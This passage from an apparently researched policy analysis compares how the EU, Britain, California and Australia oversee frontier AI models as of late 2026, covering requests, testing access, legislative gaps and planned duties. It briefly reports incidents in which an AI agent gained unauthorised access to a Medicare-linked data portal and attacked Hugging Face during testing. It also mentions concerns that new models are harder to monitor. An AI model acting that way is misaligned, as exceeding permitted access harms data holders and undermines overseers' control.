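The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He had found the Office very cooperative before August. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. It opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

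Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the EU AI Office judged them insufficient and sent questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. An outside researcher who found the same documents insufficient could only have complained about them.

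By late November, the Commission wanted more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Office may lack jurisdiction. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's text offers support for both sides. It excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test involving an unreleased system. But it also obliges developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks from "development", as well as from sale and use. If the exclusion applies, the EU will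 have much the same gap as California, where the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

Critics want the Office to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

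The Office doesn't appear to have done more than ask questions by early December. Four months isn't long for a new regulator, and a company would challenge a hasty recall in court. But California's Attorney General investigated OpenAI and sued it in about the same time, using older and more general laws. The second request in the letter seems more important. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the Office in 2024, but many of them were meant to promote AI in European industry and research. An office that can't test a frontier model well will have trouble using its strongest powers.

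The Office has been more active in writing rules. It has drafted a form for the AI Act's assessments of fundamental rights, and the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Organisations that must carry out these assessments will have to use the form once it is final. Their duty to do the assessments begins on 2 December 2027. New York's employers, by contrast, published audits in whatever format they liked.

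### What Britain achieves by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that opened in November 2023, tests frontier models before and after release. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that it does this "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which republishes the answer, says AISI had tested more than 30 models by then.

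Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Several other governments' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Some regulators with full legal powers have a worse record. New York City's consumer department, for example, could fine employers but missed most of the violations in the audits it reviewed.

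But the institute sees only what companies agree to show it. In 2024 a committee of MPs was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute couldn't get unreleased models that developers had promised to share, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Hassabis's proposed body would have at most 30 days to review a model, so a 17-day delay could use up more than half its testing time.

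Companies can also limit what the public learns. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to the Prime Minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

### The ten gaps in Britain's law

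Byrne's committee had examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs praised AISI but observed that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

The committee found ten gaps in British law, and most of them correspond to a missing function of an oversight body.

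| Function | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Setting | No definition of acceptable harm or risk; weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Checking | No statutory access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no duty to provide safety evidence before release; no compulsory incident reports; weak protection for whistleblowers |
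| Sanctioning | No power to restrict or halt deployment; inadequate liability and redress |

None of the ten is about interpreting rules, probably because Britain has no rules for frontier models. The committee did ask for regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology. It also wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, the kind of decision a standards committee is badly placed to make.

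One way to fill the gaps would be to turn AISI into the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes this because the new role would threaten AISI's reputation as a trusted, independent technical body. The worry is reasonable, since a developer may tell an adviser about a flaw that it would hide from an inspector who could fine it. But Parliament could give the legal powers to another agency and have AISI do that agency's testing. The American nuclear industry has long divided inspection and enforcement in a similar way.

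A right of access would have limited reach, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there late or not at all. Parliament would find it much harder to require access to a model that an American company was using only in its California offices. The committee accepted that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, and wants an international convention as well as domestic law.

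Prime Minister Andy Burnham adopted some of the committee's principles on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails", including rapid incident reporting and checks by independent experts. Burnham suggested to MPs that these experts could work inside the companies. He also offered AISI's help to developers and other governments, and promised that it would publish proposals for international standards. He didn't announce any legal power over models.

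British governments have been close to legislating on AI for some time. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that one government told MPs it would shortly consult on binding rules and put the institute on a statutory footing. In July 2025, a minister promised AI legislation in another answer on Parallel Parliament. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne in September 2026 that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

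In Britain, many regulators deal with some of the harms from everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that no single body coordinates these regulators. Someone harmed by an AI system may therefore find that no regulator can provide a remedy.

### Australia's plan

Australia started to legislate after an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier developers, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

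*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six planned duties. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report significant incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* gives a similar account of the government's announcement.

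If the legislation matches the announcement, Australia will fill several of the gaps the British MPs found, including evaluation and incident reports. None of the six duties would let the regulator stop a release, although it could impose significant penalties. The review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

This is still only a plan. Mills expects legislation in early 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government hadn't set a date. The government hasn't published a bill, specified the penalties or explained where the regulator would find its testers. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise could help with the testing, and a small country might do better to borrow a good testing team than to build a second-rate one.

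### California's "trust but verify"

California has chosen a lighter design, which Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". Because developers have most of the expertise, under SB 53 they write their own safety frameworks and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The design is meant to give legislators more evidence about AI's risks when they write the next law.

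So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they report. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the law gives no state agency the right to test a model, and the Attorney General can demand internal records only once he has a reason to investigate.

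Singer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Even with better verification, the state would still be checking companies against promises they wrote themselves. Suppose a company's framework promises "appropriate" tests for dangerous cyber capability. An inspector with full access could confirm that the company ran three tests it considered appropriate, and report full compliance without learning whether the model was safe. The EU's code of practice has the same weakness. Fixing it requires a publicly set minimum standard more than additional inspectors. California's November recommendations include such a minimum, but the Legislature hasn't acted on them yet.

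### How good is the case against public bodies?

Sceptics of public oversight are right that few people can test a frontier model well and that governments pay them badly. In an invented example, eight developers each release six important models a year, and a regulator has six specialists spend four weeks testing each of the 48 models. The regulator would need 1,152 specialist-weeks a year, or about 25 people working 46 weeks each. Paying all 25 the $800,000 that Mueller and Yoo cite for some new PhDs would cost $20 million a year, plus computing.

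That is small compared with the £500 million that Britain's latest Budget put into frontier testing and cyber defence, although most of that may go to protecting hospitals, schools and councils. The main obstacle is probably government pay rules, which make it awkward to pay a tester several times a minister's salary. In 2024, British MPs called £10 million for the country's existing regulators "clearly insufficient", according to Wired-Gov.

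A private body has the advantage of not being bound by civil service pay scales, but it can't increase the supply of experts and would have to recruit many of them from the companies it tests. Governments have a similar problem. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge in both directions, but an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it leniently.

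It is also fair to criticize public oversight as slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a member of the House of Lords warned ministers not to repeat the experience of Britain's Online Safety Act and still be discussing AI legislation in seven years. But most of these delays came before a public body had any powers. Once it could enforce the rules, the AI Office sent its first requests within three weeks, and California was fairly quick to sue OpenAI. This suggests that legislators should grant broad powers early and let an agency settle the details, as the Tony Blair Institute also recommends.

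Private bodies are slow for some of the same reasons, as Europe's late standards showed. An industry body could start sooner because it doesn't need a statute, but without one it couldn't compel anyone to take part.

Political pressure may be the most serious objection to public oversight bodies. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which is trying to persuade Washington to join a global agreement on AI while investigating two of the largest American AI companies. The Commission's leaders might be tempted to treat the companies leniently to get the agreement. An independent agency would be better protected from this pressure, though a government can still cut an agency's budget or replace its head.

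A private body would face this pressure too. When the White House wanted to keep new models from British testers, it asked the developers, which are private companies. An industry-funded tester would have faced the same request, and would also have to worry about how its members would react to a bad result.

Unlike private bodies, American states also face the risk that Congress will override their laws. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to do this for rules on AI development. According to surveys that Uuk cites, Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so Congress may be less willing to agree. Overriding state law wouldn't have to weaken public oversight, because one federal regulator might well do better than several states with different rules. But in the same framework, the White House advises against creating one.

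One advantage of public bodies, which the sceptics tend to overlook, is that other public bodies can examine them. New Yorkers know how badly the city enforced its hiring law because the state audited the city's work. British MPs could question the Prime Minister about AISI in public. Nobody outside the three companies would have a right to examine the Standards Authority in this way.

### Four governments compared

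The table covers only frontier models, as of early December 2026. "Held" means the law gives a public body the function, "exercised" means a public body has used it, and "absent" means the law gives it to no public body.

| Function | European Union | United Kingdom | California | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Exercised, through the AI Act and its code of practice | Absent; AISI will propose international standards | Exercised, but developers write their own frameworks | Absent; six duties planned |
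| Interpreting | Exercised, through Commission guidelines; courts have the final word | Absent | Held by the courts; no ruling yet on a developer's framework | Absent |
| Checking | Exercised, through formal questions; power to test models held but apparently unused | Absent in law; exercised by agreement with developers | Exercised, through a subpoena; no power to test models | Absent; independent evaluation and incident reports planned |
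| Sanctioning | Held, up to recall and fines of 3% of turnover; apparently unused | Absent | Held under SB 53; the state has sued OpenAI under other laws | Absent; penalties planned |
| Revising | Held; the Commission can change the computing threshold unless Parliament or the member states object | Absent | Held by the Legislature; yearly recommendations on key definitions begin in 2027 | Absent |
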